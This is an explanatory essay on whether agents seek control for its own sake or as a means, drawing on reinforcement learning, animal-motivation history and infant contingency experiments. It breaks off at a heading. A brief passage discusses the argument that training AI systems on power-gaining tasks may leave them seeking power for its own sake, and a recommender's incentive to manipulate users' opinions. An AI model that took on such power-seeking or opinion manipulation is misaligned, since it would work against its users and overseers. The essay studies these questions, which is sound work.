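# Is control-seeking an intrinsic drive or an instrumental subgoal in learning agents?

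## What it means to want control for itself or as a means

An agent has control over its surroundings to the degree that its choice of action affects what happens next. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever has some control over its meals, while a rat that gets the same food from a timer has none. Animals, human infants and some artificial agents act in ways that tend to gain or keep control, and such behaviour counts as control-seeking whatever its cause. Researchers have long disagreed about the cause. An agent might want control for its own sake, as it wants warmth. It might have come to value control because good things followed when it had some. Or it might work out, case by case, that control would help it get something else it wants.

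"Control" in this debate means the agent's own influence over the world around it. Human control of AI systems is a different subject.

### Reward, value and two ways of choosing

The clearest vocabulary for distinguishing these possibilities comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its situation, picks an action and gets some consequence back. Examples include a rat and a program that adjusts the valves in a refinery and learns from the yield.

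Reward is the number the agent receives after acting, and it indicates what is good right now. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action over the longer run. A hallway gives no reward, but it can have a high value if it leads to the kitchen. Value depends on reward, since without reward there would be nothing to predict. In everyday English, "she values control" can mean either that control itself is rewarding to her or that she expects it to lead to rewards.

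An agent can be rewarded for something other than success at a task set by someone else. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic when the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. Such a reward can be based on novelty or influence. To reward influence, a programmer can write a reward that rises whenever the agent's actions affect what it observes next.

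Given some reward, an agent can choose its actions in two quite different ways. Model-free learning amounts to repeating what paid. The agent stores an estimate for each action and corrects it after each try:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. In tasks with several steps, the value of the next situation is added to the reward inside the brackets, so value spreads backward from the kitchen to the hallway. The agent doesn't need to know what its action brings about to follow this procedure.

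In planning, or model-based choice, an agent uses a model to predict the consequences of its actions and compares possible courses of action before taking one. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes the tradeoff between planning and model-free learning. Planning is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a planner can act on new information immediately, without first experiencing the consequences. Model-free learning is fast and takes little computation, but it discards information about which specific outcome followed which action.

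Rats seem to use both. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third such session none of the injected rats would eat a pellet. A day later they returned the lever, disconnected from the dispenser, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start. Since no rat had ever felt sick after a press, the injected rats had apparently combined two facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Most researchers accept this as planning, though not all. In a 1982 follow-up by Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after pellets were paired with nausea, while rats that had made 500 carried on pressing.

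Psychologists call overtrained actions habitual. *Motivational control of habits* describes the model-free account of them, in which the brain retrieves a stored action value without consulting a model of the world. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* explains that such actions change only gradually, after repeated experience of the new outcome. Long practice may not affect people as it did Adams's rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that all failed to create habits in healthy volunteers through repetition.

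### Three ways to end up seeking control

Imagine three cleaning robots, each of which wedges doors open as it goes about a building.

The designers of one robot rewarded it for every door it can get through, as well as for clean floors. Control has intrinsic value for this robot, so it would wedge doors open even in a building with no dirt.

Another robot is rewarded only for clean floors. It once wedged a door by accident and cleaned more rooms that day, so it now has a high value estimate for wedging doors. Control has a learned value for this robot, even though it has no plan involving doors and could not predict how a closed one would affect its cleaning.

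The last robot is also rewarded only for clean floors, and it has never wedged a door open. It has a map and a model of how doors behave, and the model predicts that a closed door will cut it off from four dirty rooms. For this robot, control is an instrumental subgoal, which it seeks because its planning shows that control serves a further goal.

Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell used a similar three-way division in an online exchange about human drives. A single agent can fit more than one category, because intrinsic value depends on what the reward contains, while learning and planning are ways of pursuing it. A robot rewarded for opening doors could plan a route to them or repeat movements that opened doors before. The hard question is usually whether the reward includes control itself or control is valuable only for what it leads to.

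In computer science, *Agent Incentives* (2021) makes the idea of control as a means precise by defining an "instrumental control incentive". Suppose an agent could choose how its decision influences one variable without changing the decision's other effects. If that choice would matter to how well the agent can do, the agent has an incentive to control the variable. The paper's example is a system that recommends content, which may have such an incentive over its users' opinions if changing them raises its utility.

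*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive to control a variable from an intention to control it. The incentive depends on whether the best available policies would gain or lose from control of the variable, while the intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Both require the variable to lie on a path from the agent's decision to its utility in a causal diagram. The robot with the lucky accident and the robot with the map, for example, fit the same diagram. A diagram can therefore show that control might benefit an agent, but it leaves open whether the agent seeks control for that reason.

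Some people doubt that the distinction is worth drawing. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) argues that when AI systems are trained on tasks that involve gaining power, training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking, and there is a decent chance that they will come to seek power for its own sake. The writer gwern replied that he saw no difference between such an "intrinsic" drive and an ordinary instrumental one. He pointed out that every agent at some level stops deliberating and just acts. Muscles contract in response to nerve signals, for example, but nobody thinks contracting them is one of the person's goals. In his view, an agent that saves without being able to say what for is only being prudent, which is useful to it.

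He is right about the normal case. As long as control is useful, the three robots are equally good at wedging doors and cause the same problem for anyone who wants the doors shut. They behave differently when control stops being useful or when someone penalizes it. Whether an agent then gives up control at once, slowly or not at all matters in practice to the people who have to live with it.

### Present workings and origins

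"Why does the agent seek control?" can also be a question about history. An answer might describe what goes on inside the agent today or explain how it came to be built that way. Biologists have long distinguished these as proximate and ultimate causes, a distinction Ernst Mayr argued for in 1961. Arguments about control quickly go wrong when they confuse the two.

Taste is the standard example of an intrinsic preference that exists because it is, or was, useful. People cannot directly sense the nutritional content of most foods, but they evolved a liking for certain tastes, which led them to a reasonable diet in ancestral conditions. The liking is intrinsic in how people work now, since nobody needs to calculate calories to enjoy honey. A liking for control could likewise be intrinsic and exist because it was useful. Belikov argues more generally that organisms get no reward function from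 nature, so evolution must have produced intrinsic preferences of some kind. A designer can deliberately do the same by adding a reward for influence to a robot whose real task gives rewards too rarely to learn from.

Two common inferences are therefore invalid. The fact that control helps animals survive does not show that any animal seeks it in order to survive. Nor is an animal's wanting control for itself evidence against the view that natural selection favoured the want for its benefits.

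Learned value is also a fact about how the agent works now, even though its definition refers to the past. The agent stores an estimate that still depends on reward, so if the reward stops, the estimate falls.

### A switch that stops paying

Suppose that pressing a switch lights a lamp and drops a piece of food. The food gives a reward of 1, and the effort of pressing subtracts 0.1. Three agents have used the switch for a long time, and each presses whenever it expects a press to bring a reward of more than 0.1. The first is a planner and the second is a model-free learner, and food is the only reward for both. The third, the effect-seeker, is also model-free but gets an additional intrinsic reward of 0.2 whenever its press has an effect, such as lighting the lamp. Then the food runs out for good, but the lamp still works.

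When someone tells the planner that presses no longer bring food, its model predicts that a press is worth 0. This is less than 0.1, so the planner stops without pressing again. The other two agents cannot use this information and have to learn by pressing. With a learning rate of 0.5, each press without food moves their estimates halfway toward what the press actually brought.

| Presses since the food stopped | Learner's estimate | Effect-seeker's estimate |
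|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2625 |

After three presses, the learner's estimate is 0.125, still above the 0.1 penalty for a press, so it presses again. After the fourth, its estimate is below the penalty and it stops. The effect-seeker's estimate also falls, but only toward 0.2, so it never stops pressing.

An observer can't tell the three agents apart from a single press. While the food is coming, they expect 1, 1 and 1.2 from pressing, so all of them press. A press after the food has stopped is little more informative, because it could come from the effect-seeker, from the learner while its estimate is still falling, or from a planner that hasn't been told about the change. This problem is general, since many different reward signals can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. To separate the three, an observer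 has to compare their behaviour across changed conditions.

### Four tests

The most obvious test, used in the example, is to withdraw the further benefit and see whether the agent persists. How long to wait depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the pure learner would make 22 presses before giving up, and an experimenter who stopped watching after ten would have mistaken it for an effect-seeker. At a rate of zero, it would never stop. A trained AI model whose parameters no longer change is in roughly that position, so persistence alone cannot show that its training put control into the reward. Stopping is ambiguous too. At the original learning rate, an effect-seeker with an intrinsic reward of 0.05 instead of 0.2 would quit after five presses, only one more than the pure learner.

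Testing the agents in a new context avoids some of this. The new room has a lever that rings a bell and has never produced food. The planner leaves the lever alone if it knows there is no food. The learner has no stored value for it. The effect-seeker keeps ringing the bell once a couple of exploratory tries have raised its estimate enough to outweigh the effort of pressing. Generalisation can spoil the result, because a learner that treats the lever as a kind of switch will carry over some of the old value and press for a while before that value wears off.

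Adding a penalty to each press shows how much an agent values control, not only whether it does. Once the food has stopped and the effect-seeker's estimate of a press's value has settled near 0.2, it will press at any penalty below 0.2 and refuse above it, so the largest penalty it accepts is a measure of how much the effect is worth to it. The food has to stop first because, while it is still coming, even an agent with no interest in control will accept a penalty of nearly 1 for a press.

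After all of these changes, the agent could still just like the lamp's light. To test whether it values influence or light, the experimenter has to remove the influence while keeping the stimulation the same. Psychologists do this with a yoked control group, whose members receive the same lights or sounds as the experimental subjects but cannot affect them. In the lamp example, the agent could choose between a room where each press lights the lamp and a room where the lamp comes on just as often by itself. An agent that gets 0.2 from the light nets 0.1 in the room with the switch, after the 0.1 penalty for pressing, and 0.2 in the other room, so it chooses the other room. An agent that gets 0.2 from having an effect nets 0.1 with the switch and nothing without it, so it chooses the room with the switch. With real subjects, whoever presses the switch also knows when the light will come, so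 a preference for the switch could be a preference for predictable light unless the experimenter also warns the yoked subjects before the light comes on.

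## From hunger drives to effectance motivation, 1918–1978

Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist, developed the most influential theory of motivation of the 1940s. He held that animals learn whatever relieves their bodily needs. On this view, an animal that seemed to enjoy control had learned to value it because it had led to food, drink or escape from pain. The theory did not allow for an agent like the effect-seeker, which keeps working a switch because the switch does something.

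### Drives before and after Hull

Robert Woodworth borrowed the idea of a drive from machinery to describe whatever sets behaviour going. He counted hunger and fear as drives, but in 1918 he argued that almost any activity can supply its own drive once it is under way. People who have to shift a heavy stone, for example, start for a practical reason but soon enjoy the contest with it. Woodworth thought people take an interest in nearly any change they can steer through their own activity, provided it is difficult but they might succeed. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, credit him with the phrase "pleasure of being a cause". Karl Groos had made a similar claim about animals twenty years earlier in *The Play of Animals*, where he called "joy in ability or power" the most important psychic feature of play.

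Behaviourism pushed most of this aside, and Hull gave drives a much narrower basis. In 1943 he traced them to four needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need creates a drive, the drive pushes the animal into activity, and whatever the animal does just before the drive falls becomes more likely next time. Hull wanted to calculate behaviour as well as describe it. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, made the strength of a learned tendency a product of several terms:

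tendency to respond = drive × habit strength × stimulus intensity × size of reward × promptness of reward

Habit strength starts at 0 and rises toward 1 as rewards accumulate. Because habit strength is multiplied by drive, a rat with a fully learned habit but no drive should do nothing.

Hull had an explanation for why well-fed animals stay active. Anything that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding too, which he called secondary reinforcement. If a young monkey often gets fruit by pulling a branch toward it, the bending of the branch becomes a reward in itself. A secondary reinforcer can make other things rewarding in turn, so the monkey may come to find it rewarding to move lids and latches, and eventually anything that gives way when it pulls. Hull also allowed for secondary drives. If an animal repeatedly meets certain cues while a need is strong and then gets sudden relief,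 the cues alone can later arouse a drive. A monkey with a full stomach might therefore still be restless in a place where it used to be hungry.

In reinforcement learning terms, this makes control a learned value, which can be tested. An animal whose control has never led to food or relief should not care about control. An animal whose control used to lead to food should gradually lose interest in it once control no longer does, because, as Ryan and colleagues explain, a secondary reinforcer keeps its power only if it is occasionally paired again with the relief of a real need.

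### Puzzles, lights and a door

One of the early results that were awkward for hunger-based theories came in 1930, when Henry Nissen found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a new part of a maze. The shock was painful, the new area held no food, and the rats had never been fed or shocked there.

The best-known challenge came from Harry Harlow's laboratory in Wisconsin. In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four rhesus monkeys a small mechanical puzzle in their home cages. To solve it, a monkey had to remove a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp, which opened nothing. Four other monkeys got the same puzzle already undone, and neither group received food for touching it. After twelve days, the monkeys given the assembled puzzle took it apart efficiently, and the others did not. When the experimenters added food to the puzzle, the skilled monkeys got worse at it.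 In another experiment that year, two monkeys learned a six-part puzzle without food and were still working at it after about ten hours of repeated tests, though less eagerly than at the start.

A follower of Hull could answer that these monkeys had used their hands to get food all their lives, so their interest in the puzzle came from associating handling things with eating. If so, their interest should have weakened over twelve days in which the puzzle earned them no food, but they improved instead. They still picked up their daily meals by hand, though, which might have maintained the general value of handling things. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that monkeys learn without an immediate bodily reward, but weaker evidence about where their interest came from.

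Robert Butler found that monkeys would learn to push the correct one of two coloured cards when the only reward was thirty seconds of looking out at the laboratory. He shut each monkey in an opaque box with two covered windows, each marked by a card of a different colour, and only the window with the correct colour would open.

Rodents would work for even less, such as a light turning on. Kish reported in 1955 that mice touched a bar more often when each touch turned on a weak light. In the same year, Marx, Henderson and Roberts first measured how often rats pressed a bar in the dark when pressing did nothing, because a rat in a bare box will press a bar now and then anyway. When presses began to turn on a light, the rats pressed more than they had before.

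Neal Miller, who was sympathetic to drive theory, tested Hull's secondary drives more directly. In 1948 he had shown that fear could work as Hull proposed. He shocked rats in a white compartment, then stopped the shocks, and found that the rats would learn to turn a wheel, and later to press a bar, to get out. The compartment had come to arouse fear, and escaping relieved it.

Myers and Miller ran a similar test with hunger in 1954. Hungry rats learned to go from one compartment to another, where they found food. The experimenters then fed the rats fully and closed the door between the compartments, so that a rat had to press a bar to open it. If the first compartment had come to arouse a learned version of hunger, only the rats with food training should have learned to press the bar. However, rats that had never found food on the other side learned about as well as the trained rats. Myers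 and Miller titled their paper *Failure to find a learned drive based on hunger* and suggested that the rats learned to press the bar in order to explore.

Myers and Miller's result does not rule out a secondary drive based on hunger. Calvin, Bicknell and Sperling had reported one in 1953, when rats that had repeatedly been very hungry in a striped box later ate more there than rats that had been nearly full in it. Siegel and MacDonnell could not reproduce the effect a year later. The rats without food training in Myers and Miller's experiment are more informative, because they had nothing to associate with the second compartment and pressed the bar anyway. It was unclear, though, whether they wanted to open the door, see the other side or get out of a small box.

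### Repairs to drive theory

Some theorists proposed that new things make animals anxious and that exploring relieves the anxiety. But an anxious animal can also stay away, and rats generally explored less when frightened. Harlow added that his monkeys looked excited by new objects, not afraid.

Secondary reinforcement was harder to dismiss, since any animal old enough to test has already eaten. Ryan and colleagues reject it for two reasons. Animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploration leads to food. Exploration also persists for a long time without bringing food, as it would if exploring were itself a primary reward.

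The remaining way to repair Hull's theory was to add drives to his list. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, Butler a visual-exploration drive, Montgomery an exploratory drive and Isaac a drive to avoid boredom. None of these came from a bodily deficit, and nobody could say what was reduced when the animal got what it wanted, so they had little in common with Hull's drives except the name. Even their relation to hunger was unclear. Montgomery found that hungry rats explored less and concluded that hunger had weakened the exploratory drive. Alderstein and Fehrer, using a more complex maze, found that hungry rats explored much more than fed ones.

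### White's argument for effectance

Robert White, a personality psychologist at Harvard, thought the repairs had failed for the same reason. In *Motivation reconsidered* (White, 1959), he proposed that the puzzles, the light switches and much of children's play belong in one category, and that bodily drives are the wrong model for all of them.

White began with competence, which he defined as an organism's capacity to interact effectively with its environment. Mammals, especially humans, are born with little of it and need a great deal of practice to learn to grasp things, move around, attract attention and use objects. White saw this practice in the play of kittens and children, who keep returning to certain things, vary what they do to them and follow up on the results. He thought this behavior was too selective and persistent to be just an overflow of energy, so it had to have a motive.

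White called the motive effectance and the satisfaction it brings a feeling of efficacy. The feeling comes from activity that changes something and lets the animal try further changes. An animal can get it without eating or escaping from anything.

White argued that effectance gets its energy from the nervous system itself and, unlike hunger, does not begin with a shortage in the body's tissues. It shows most clearly when an animal is fed, rested and safe, which is when Hull's equation would predict the least activity. A strong drive interrupts it, so a hungry child stops playing. White thought of it as a moderate motive that fills the time between emergencies, and young animals have enough of that time to learn a great deal.

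Play also has no consummatory act, meaning one that completes the behaviour and turns off the motive, as eating does for hunger. A child who knocks over a tower of blocks usually wants to build another. White thought the satisfaction comes from the activity while it lasts, and that interest fades when a thing has no new possibilities left.

Finally, White argued that natural selection could have favoured effectance because an animal that spends its spare hours finding out what it can do will later be better at getting food and avoiding danger. But the kitten and the child with the blocks play because it is interesting, not because they plan to prepare for adulthood or become competent. White therefore treated control-seeking as an intrinsic motive that evolved because it was useful, much like a taste for sweetness.

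Drive theory still had supporters after White's paper. Two years later, Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior*, judged Hull's theory "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess", though he thought parts of it might be inadequate. The historian of psychology Ernest Hilgard later dated the end of motivation as a field to White's paper.

### A motive or only a name for the behaviour?

If the only evidence for effectance is that animals play with things, saying they play because of effectance explains nothing. Psychologists had made the same complaint about Edward Thorndike's early theory of learning, in which animals repeat actions followed by "satisfiers". If an experimenter can recognise a satisfier only by seeing that the animal repeats the action, the theory is circular.

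In 1950, Paul Meehl had proposed a way to keep explanations by reward from being circular. An experimenter can identify a reward in one situation and use it to predict learning in another. Effectance could be tested the same way, by checking whether a monkey that works hard at a hasp also learns a new task when the only reward is the chance to make a lever move. White did not propose such a test. He gathered cases that looked alike, and his concept covered so much, from crawling to language and thought, that it was hard to say what would count against it.

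Novelty and stimulation are more serious rivals, because they can explain much of the same behaviour without assuming any interest in control. Butler's monkeys wanted to see out, and may not have cared whether they opened the window themselves. Rats also choose between places by appearance. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* describes earlier work by Sackett, Lee and Treat, who raised rats under sensory deprivation and then tested them in a T-shaped maze. These rats went to food in a checkerboard-patterned goal area but not to food in a plainer one. A rat has the same control over where it ends up whichever way it turns, so a liking for control cannot explain the preference.

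Light-onset studies have the same weakness. A mouse that turned on the light both saw a change and caused it. Some researchers in the 1950s thought such changes were rewarding because they activated an arousal system in the brainstem, in which case a flash would be rewarding whether or not the mouse caused it. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of causing it, an experimenter would need a yoked control group and a test of whether mice prefer to control the light or receive the same changes without control. Psychologists soon used yoked groups with human infants.

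White thought Harlow's hasp was good evidence against the novelty explanation. Monkeys with the hasp in their cages solved it as many as seven or eight times over several days, even though it opened onto nothing. By the seventh time it was not very new, but it still moved and clicked. Repetition is limited evidence, though, because White also expected interest to fade when an object ran out of possibilities, and a novelty-seeker would lose interest at about the same time. An agent with a fixed reward for every effect, like the effect-seeker with its lamp, would not lose interest at all.

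### Harter's anagrams

In 1978, the developmental psychologist Susan Harter set out to make White's idea testable. She broke effectance into parts and asked how each changes with age. Her model covered failure as well as success, and it linked the pleasure of succeeding to the difficulty of the task. In her model, children whose parents reward their attempts at mastery gradually learn to reward themselves, while children who get little encouragement come to depend on outside approval. Harter treated a child's sense of competence and control as both a result of this history and an influence on what the child tries next.

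In an experiment published the same year, she gave sixth-grade children anagrams of three to six letters and recorded how much they smiled when they solved them. They smiled more at harder anagrams up to a point, and less at the hardest. Children who believed they were working for grades chose easier anagrams and showed less pleasure than those who believed they were playing a game.

Because smiling is a separate measure from choosing or persisting, the experiment partly avoids the charge of circularity. But it is a better test of challenge than of control. A child who makes a word from three letters has had as definite an effect as one who makes a word from five. If having an effect were all that mattered, the short anagrams should have produced as many smiles as the longer ones. The children seem to have enjoyed succeeding at something they might have failed at, as Woodworth had suggested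 sixty years before.

### Deci and the need for competence

In 1971 Edward Deci published three experiments that measured intrinsic motivation in adults. In the first, 24 students assembled shapes from puzzle pieces in three sessions, and in the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. From the first session to the third, after the pay had stopped, the paid group's average time on the puzzle during these breaks fell by about 50 seconds, while the unpaid group's rose by about 28. With twelve students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the third experiment he used praise instead of money, and praise tended to support interest.

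*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) identifies two main contributions by Deci: the free period, which gave social psychologists a behavioural measure of intrinsic motivation, and the finding that people lose interest when a reward feels like an attempt to control them. Deci's explanation drew on White and on Richard deCharms, who had argued in 1968 that people want to feel they are the origin of their own actions. The free period shows that people continue without pay, but not whether they do so because they like having effects, solving problems or looking at the shapes.

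Deci and Richard Ryan developed these ideas into self-determination theory, which proposes three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. The need for competence comes from White. Autonomy means acting willingly, and a person can have either autonomy or influence over events without the other. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* also keeps White's distinction between an activity's benefits and people's reasons for doing it. Deci and Ryan write that play is adaptive for children, "but they do not play to feel competent".

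However, Deci and Ryan changed what counts as evidence for a need. A plant needs water because it withers without it, whether or not it does anything to get water. Likewise, they count competence as a need because they expect people to do badly without it. This means the theory can be tested on more than the behaviour it explains, but it also makes behaviour a less reliable sign of need. In their account, a person deprived of competence may work harder to get it, or may give up and look for a substitute, so someone who has stopped seeking control might still need it.

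Competence has remained hard to define. *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2025) uses competence and optimal challenge as a test case for replacing verbal theory with computational models. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) finds at least four meanings of the word: having effects, using skills, doing well at a task and becoming more capable. Only the first is control in the plain sense, and empowerment, a measure from artificial intelligence, is one later attempt to quantify it. The four can easily occur separately, as when a child flicks a light switch for the fiftieth time and has an effect but hardly gets better at it.

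## Infants who learn that their actions have effects, 1966–1990

Clark Hull could attribute a grown monkey's interest in latches to its years of getting food with its hands. A two-month-old baby is a harder case for his theory. It can barely aim its arms, other people bring its food, and it has had only about eight weeks to learn that having an effect on things brings rewards. In the 1960s psychologists began to ask whether babies this young notice what their actions do, and whether they care.

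In a 1966 paper, the American developmental psychologist John Watson used the term "contingency awareness" for an infant's readiness to react when an event depends on its own behaviour. Cushing (1987), in *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers*, quotes a second proposal from the same paper, that a stimulus becomes more rewarding once an infant has controlled it, even through some other action. This reverses Hull's order, since a light or a sound would get some of its value from having been under the infant's control.

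### The ribbon and the mobile

The best-known experiment began at home, when Carolyn Rovee, later Rovee-Collier, was trying to study for her doctoral exams while her six-week-old son cried. She connected his foot to his mobile with the belt of her dress. He kicked more while the belt was on and stopped when it was off. She and David Rovee published a controlled version in 1969. One reviewer had dismissed the behaviour as "something a cockroach could learn". Another refused to believe the data because Jean Piaget, the leading authority on infant thinking, had said that babies could not do this.

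*Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) describes the version of the mobile experiment that became standard. The baby lies in a crib with two stands fixed to it, one holding a mobile and the other empty, and the experimenter ties a ribbon to one of the baby's legs. For the first three minutes (baseline), the ribbon runs to the empty stand. The baby can see the mobile and feel the ribbon, but kicking doesn't move the mobile, so the experimenter can measure how often the baby ordinarily kicks. The experimenter then attaches the ribbon to the mobile's stand for nine minutes (acquisition). Each kick now shakes the mobile, and harder or faster kicks shake it more. For the last three minutes (extinction), the experimenter moves the ribbon back to the empty stand.

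Rovee and Rovee used longer phases, with 15 minutes of acquisition and five of extinction. The two- and three-month-old infants doubled their kicking within three minutes of gaining control of the mobile, and most had tripled it within six. During extinction they returned to their baseline rate. In a comparison group, the mobile moved regardless of what the infants did, and their kicking did not change between phases.

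The comparison group matters because babies kick when they are excited. Piaget had watched his two-month-old son, Laurent, wave his arms while strings joined them to the toys above his crib, and interpreted the waving as joy. If a moving mobile alone excited babies into kicking, the comparison infants should have kicked more too. But excitement could still build on itself in the group whose kicks moved the mobile. A kick moves the mobile, the movement excites the baby, and the excited baby kicks again without having learned that its kicks move the mobile.

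In 1978 Rovee-Collier and three colleagues tested this by making the mobile respond only to the leg that each baby had been using less. All 13 infants switched to that leg. The ribbon was then moved to the other leg for five of them, and four quickly switched legs again. Arousal cannot explain the switch, because it would give a baby no reason to favour the leg with the ribbon. The first switch is better evidence than the second, because 70 percent of the babies had dropped out by the final phase. In studies at home, usually no more than 5 percent dropped out.

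None of this shows that babies like control. A rat that presses a lever for food also presses more than a yoked rat that gets the same food whether or not it presses, and the obvious reason is that it wants the food. Likewise, if a baby enjoys watching a mobile move, it will kick more when kicking moves the mobile than when the mobile moves anyway. Kicking rates alone can't separate enjoyment of the sight from enjoyment of the influence. Rovee-Collier thought both mattered, and used B. F. Skinner's phrase "making the world behave" for the influence.

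### A head turn for unwanted milk

Hanuš Papoušek, a paediatrician in Prague, used a reward that babies stop wanting once they are full, even if their actions still produce it. In the 1960s he taught babies to turn their heads to the left when a bell rang by giving them milk each time they did. Newborns took about 177 trials on average to learn this, and three-month-olds took about 42. Papoušek noticed that babies who were full and refused the milk still turned their heads at the bell, and seemed pleased when the milk appeared.

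Habit can explain those turns, but hunger and a liking for milk can't, since the babies were refusing the milk. Like Adams's overtrained rats, a newborn that needs 177 trials to learn a head turn has had plenty of chances to form a habit. On this account, the turn's learned value had not yet worn off.

The babies' pleasure fits the habit account less well, because a habit can persist without enjoyment. They may have liked making the milk come, or they may have liked seeing an expected event happen, which they could have enjoyed just as much if the bell had always brought milk whatever they did. Papoušek would have needed a yoked group of well-fed babies to distinguish these explanations.

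### Smiles, coos and "The Game"

Infants had also shown pleasure with mobiles, though researchers had not planned to measure it. Uzgiris and Hunt reported in 1965 that some infants formed a "relationship" with a mobile that responded to their movements. A baby would kick, coo and laugh while watching the mobile until it had almost stopped, and then kick again. These infants also preferred the responsive mobile to an unresponsive one, but there were too few of them for a statistical test.

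Watson and Craig Ramey then ran a longer study, published in 1972. They put mobiles in the homes of two-month-olds for ten minutes a day over 14 days. One group could turn the mobile by moving their heads. A second group had a mobile that turned by itself, and a third had one that stayed still. The mothers of infants who could turn the mobile said their babies smiled, cooed and laughed at it a great deal. Two said their babies gave their first broad smiles and coos to the mobile, and smiled and cooed that way at their parents a few days later.

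The infants then came to a laboratory where all of them could control a mobile. Those who had controlled one at home learned to control this one, as did those who had seen a still one. The infants whose mobile had turned by itself failed to learn, and they failed again six weeks later, although they had seen no mobiles in between. Watson and Ramey's result suggests that infants can learn that something is beyond their influence. In 1984, however, Gekoski and Fagen varied infants' earlier experience in several ways and found that only seeing the same mobile standing still harmed later learning.

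Watson explained the smiles with what he called "The Game". Adults play games with babies in which they respond to one particular movement over and over, for example by blowing on the baby's belly every time it kicks. Watson thought these games gave babies a control over events that they rarely had otherwise. In an oral history interview for the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2004), he recalled his idea that human infants suffer from "natural deprivation": their brains can already work out what they control, but their bodies are too weak and clumsy to control much.

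According to "The Game", a baby takes a clear contingency as a sign that it has found a social partner, and so smiles and coos. People become important to babies because they play the game, and babies respond the same way to a mobile that plays it. The two mothers' reports fit this account well. So does a case in *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* (Watson, Hayes and Vietze, 1982). An eight-month-old girl at the developmental level of a six-week-old learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow, and at about that time began to smile at both the mobile and her mother. She remained severely disabled.

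If Watson was right, the smiles are weaker evidence that babies enjoy control than they seem, because a baby that smiles at a responsive mobile may be greeting it as it would a person. Watson later became less sure of the hypothesis. He told SRCD that it was to some degree wrong if newer findings held up, since they suggested that infants could recognise people directly by sight and sound. He still suspected that a baby needs the right kind of responsiveness to confirm what it sees.

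The girl with the pillow also learned three contingencies, one each for her arm, head and legs. The experimenters then arranged for one movement to do nothing except make another movement effective for four seconds. She appeared to learn to use the first to get to the second, which a greeting does not explain. This resembles the test of effectance that Robert White never ran, in which the reward is the chance to have an effect. But it is a single case, and the second movement presumably led to something worth seeing.

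### When the effect stops

Rovee-Collier and Capatides recorded babies' feelings more carefully in 1979. They showed each of ten infants two mobiles in turn, one that responded to kicks and one that did not. Five infants smiled and cooed at the responsive mobile. None did so at the unresponsive one, and only the unresponsive one made any of them cry. However, the unresponsive mobile hung motionless, so the infants who smiled might simply have liked the movement.

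When a baby takes control of a mobile, the timing of its movement changes as well as the amount, because a baby doesn't move it at regular intervals as a motor does. In 1973 Foster, Vietze and Friedman let infants watch a moving mobile until they lost interest, then tied it to their ankles, and the infants began looking at it again. Irregular movement may have contributed to this. A year later the same researchers presented regular and irregular movement without giving infants control over either, and the irregular movement held their attention longer. A yoked group can separate the effect of control from that of timing if each infant gets an exact copy of the movement that another infant produced, including the pauses.

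Michael Lewis, Steven Alessandri and Margaret Sullivan used a yoked control group in their 1990 paper *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*. They ran a string from the arm of each infant, aged two to eight months, to a switch. In the experimental group, pulling the string turned on a picture and music. The yoked infants got the same picture and music at times unrelated to their pulling. Infants with control showed more interest and enjoyment while they were learning. When the experimenters disconnected the string, these infants showed anger and briefly pulled more than before, which is known as an extinction burst. Their mood improved when the string worked again.

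Both groups had been shown the same picture and music and then lost them, so that loss alone cannot explain the difference in anger. Frustration at an action that no longer brings a reward can explain it, because the infants with control had learned to get something they liked and now the action failed. Adults get angry when a vending machine keeps their money, even though they use the machine only for what it sells, so the infants' anger doesn't show that they valued control for its own sake.

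Frustration of this sort is less likely if the reward keeps coming after the infant loses control of it. DeCasper and Carstens had come close to this condition in a 1981 study of newborns. They measured how long each baby paused between bursts of sucking, then played singing whenever a pause was long for that baby. The babies learned to pause longer. According to Cushing's review, babies fussed and cried when the singing no longer depended on their pauses, even though they still heard it. Babies who had never controlled the singing did not mind hearing it at random.

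This is some of the best evidence of the period because it separates having control from hearing the music, and because the babies were only days old and had had almost no time to learn that control leads to food. It doesn't establish what upset them, however. They might have disliked that the singing stopped following a rule, without caring whether they had been the ones controlling it.

Social expectation is another possible explanation, especially for older infants. In 1978 Edward Tronick and colleagues asked mothers to stop playing with their babies and hold their faces still. The babies tried to get a response and, when that failed, turned away unhappily. If infants treat whatever responds to them as a partner, as Watson supposed, a disconnected string might upset them in the same way as an unresponsive mother.

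### Controlling a frightening toy

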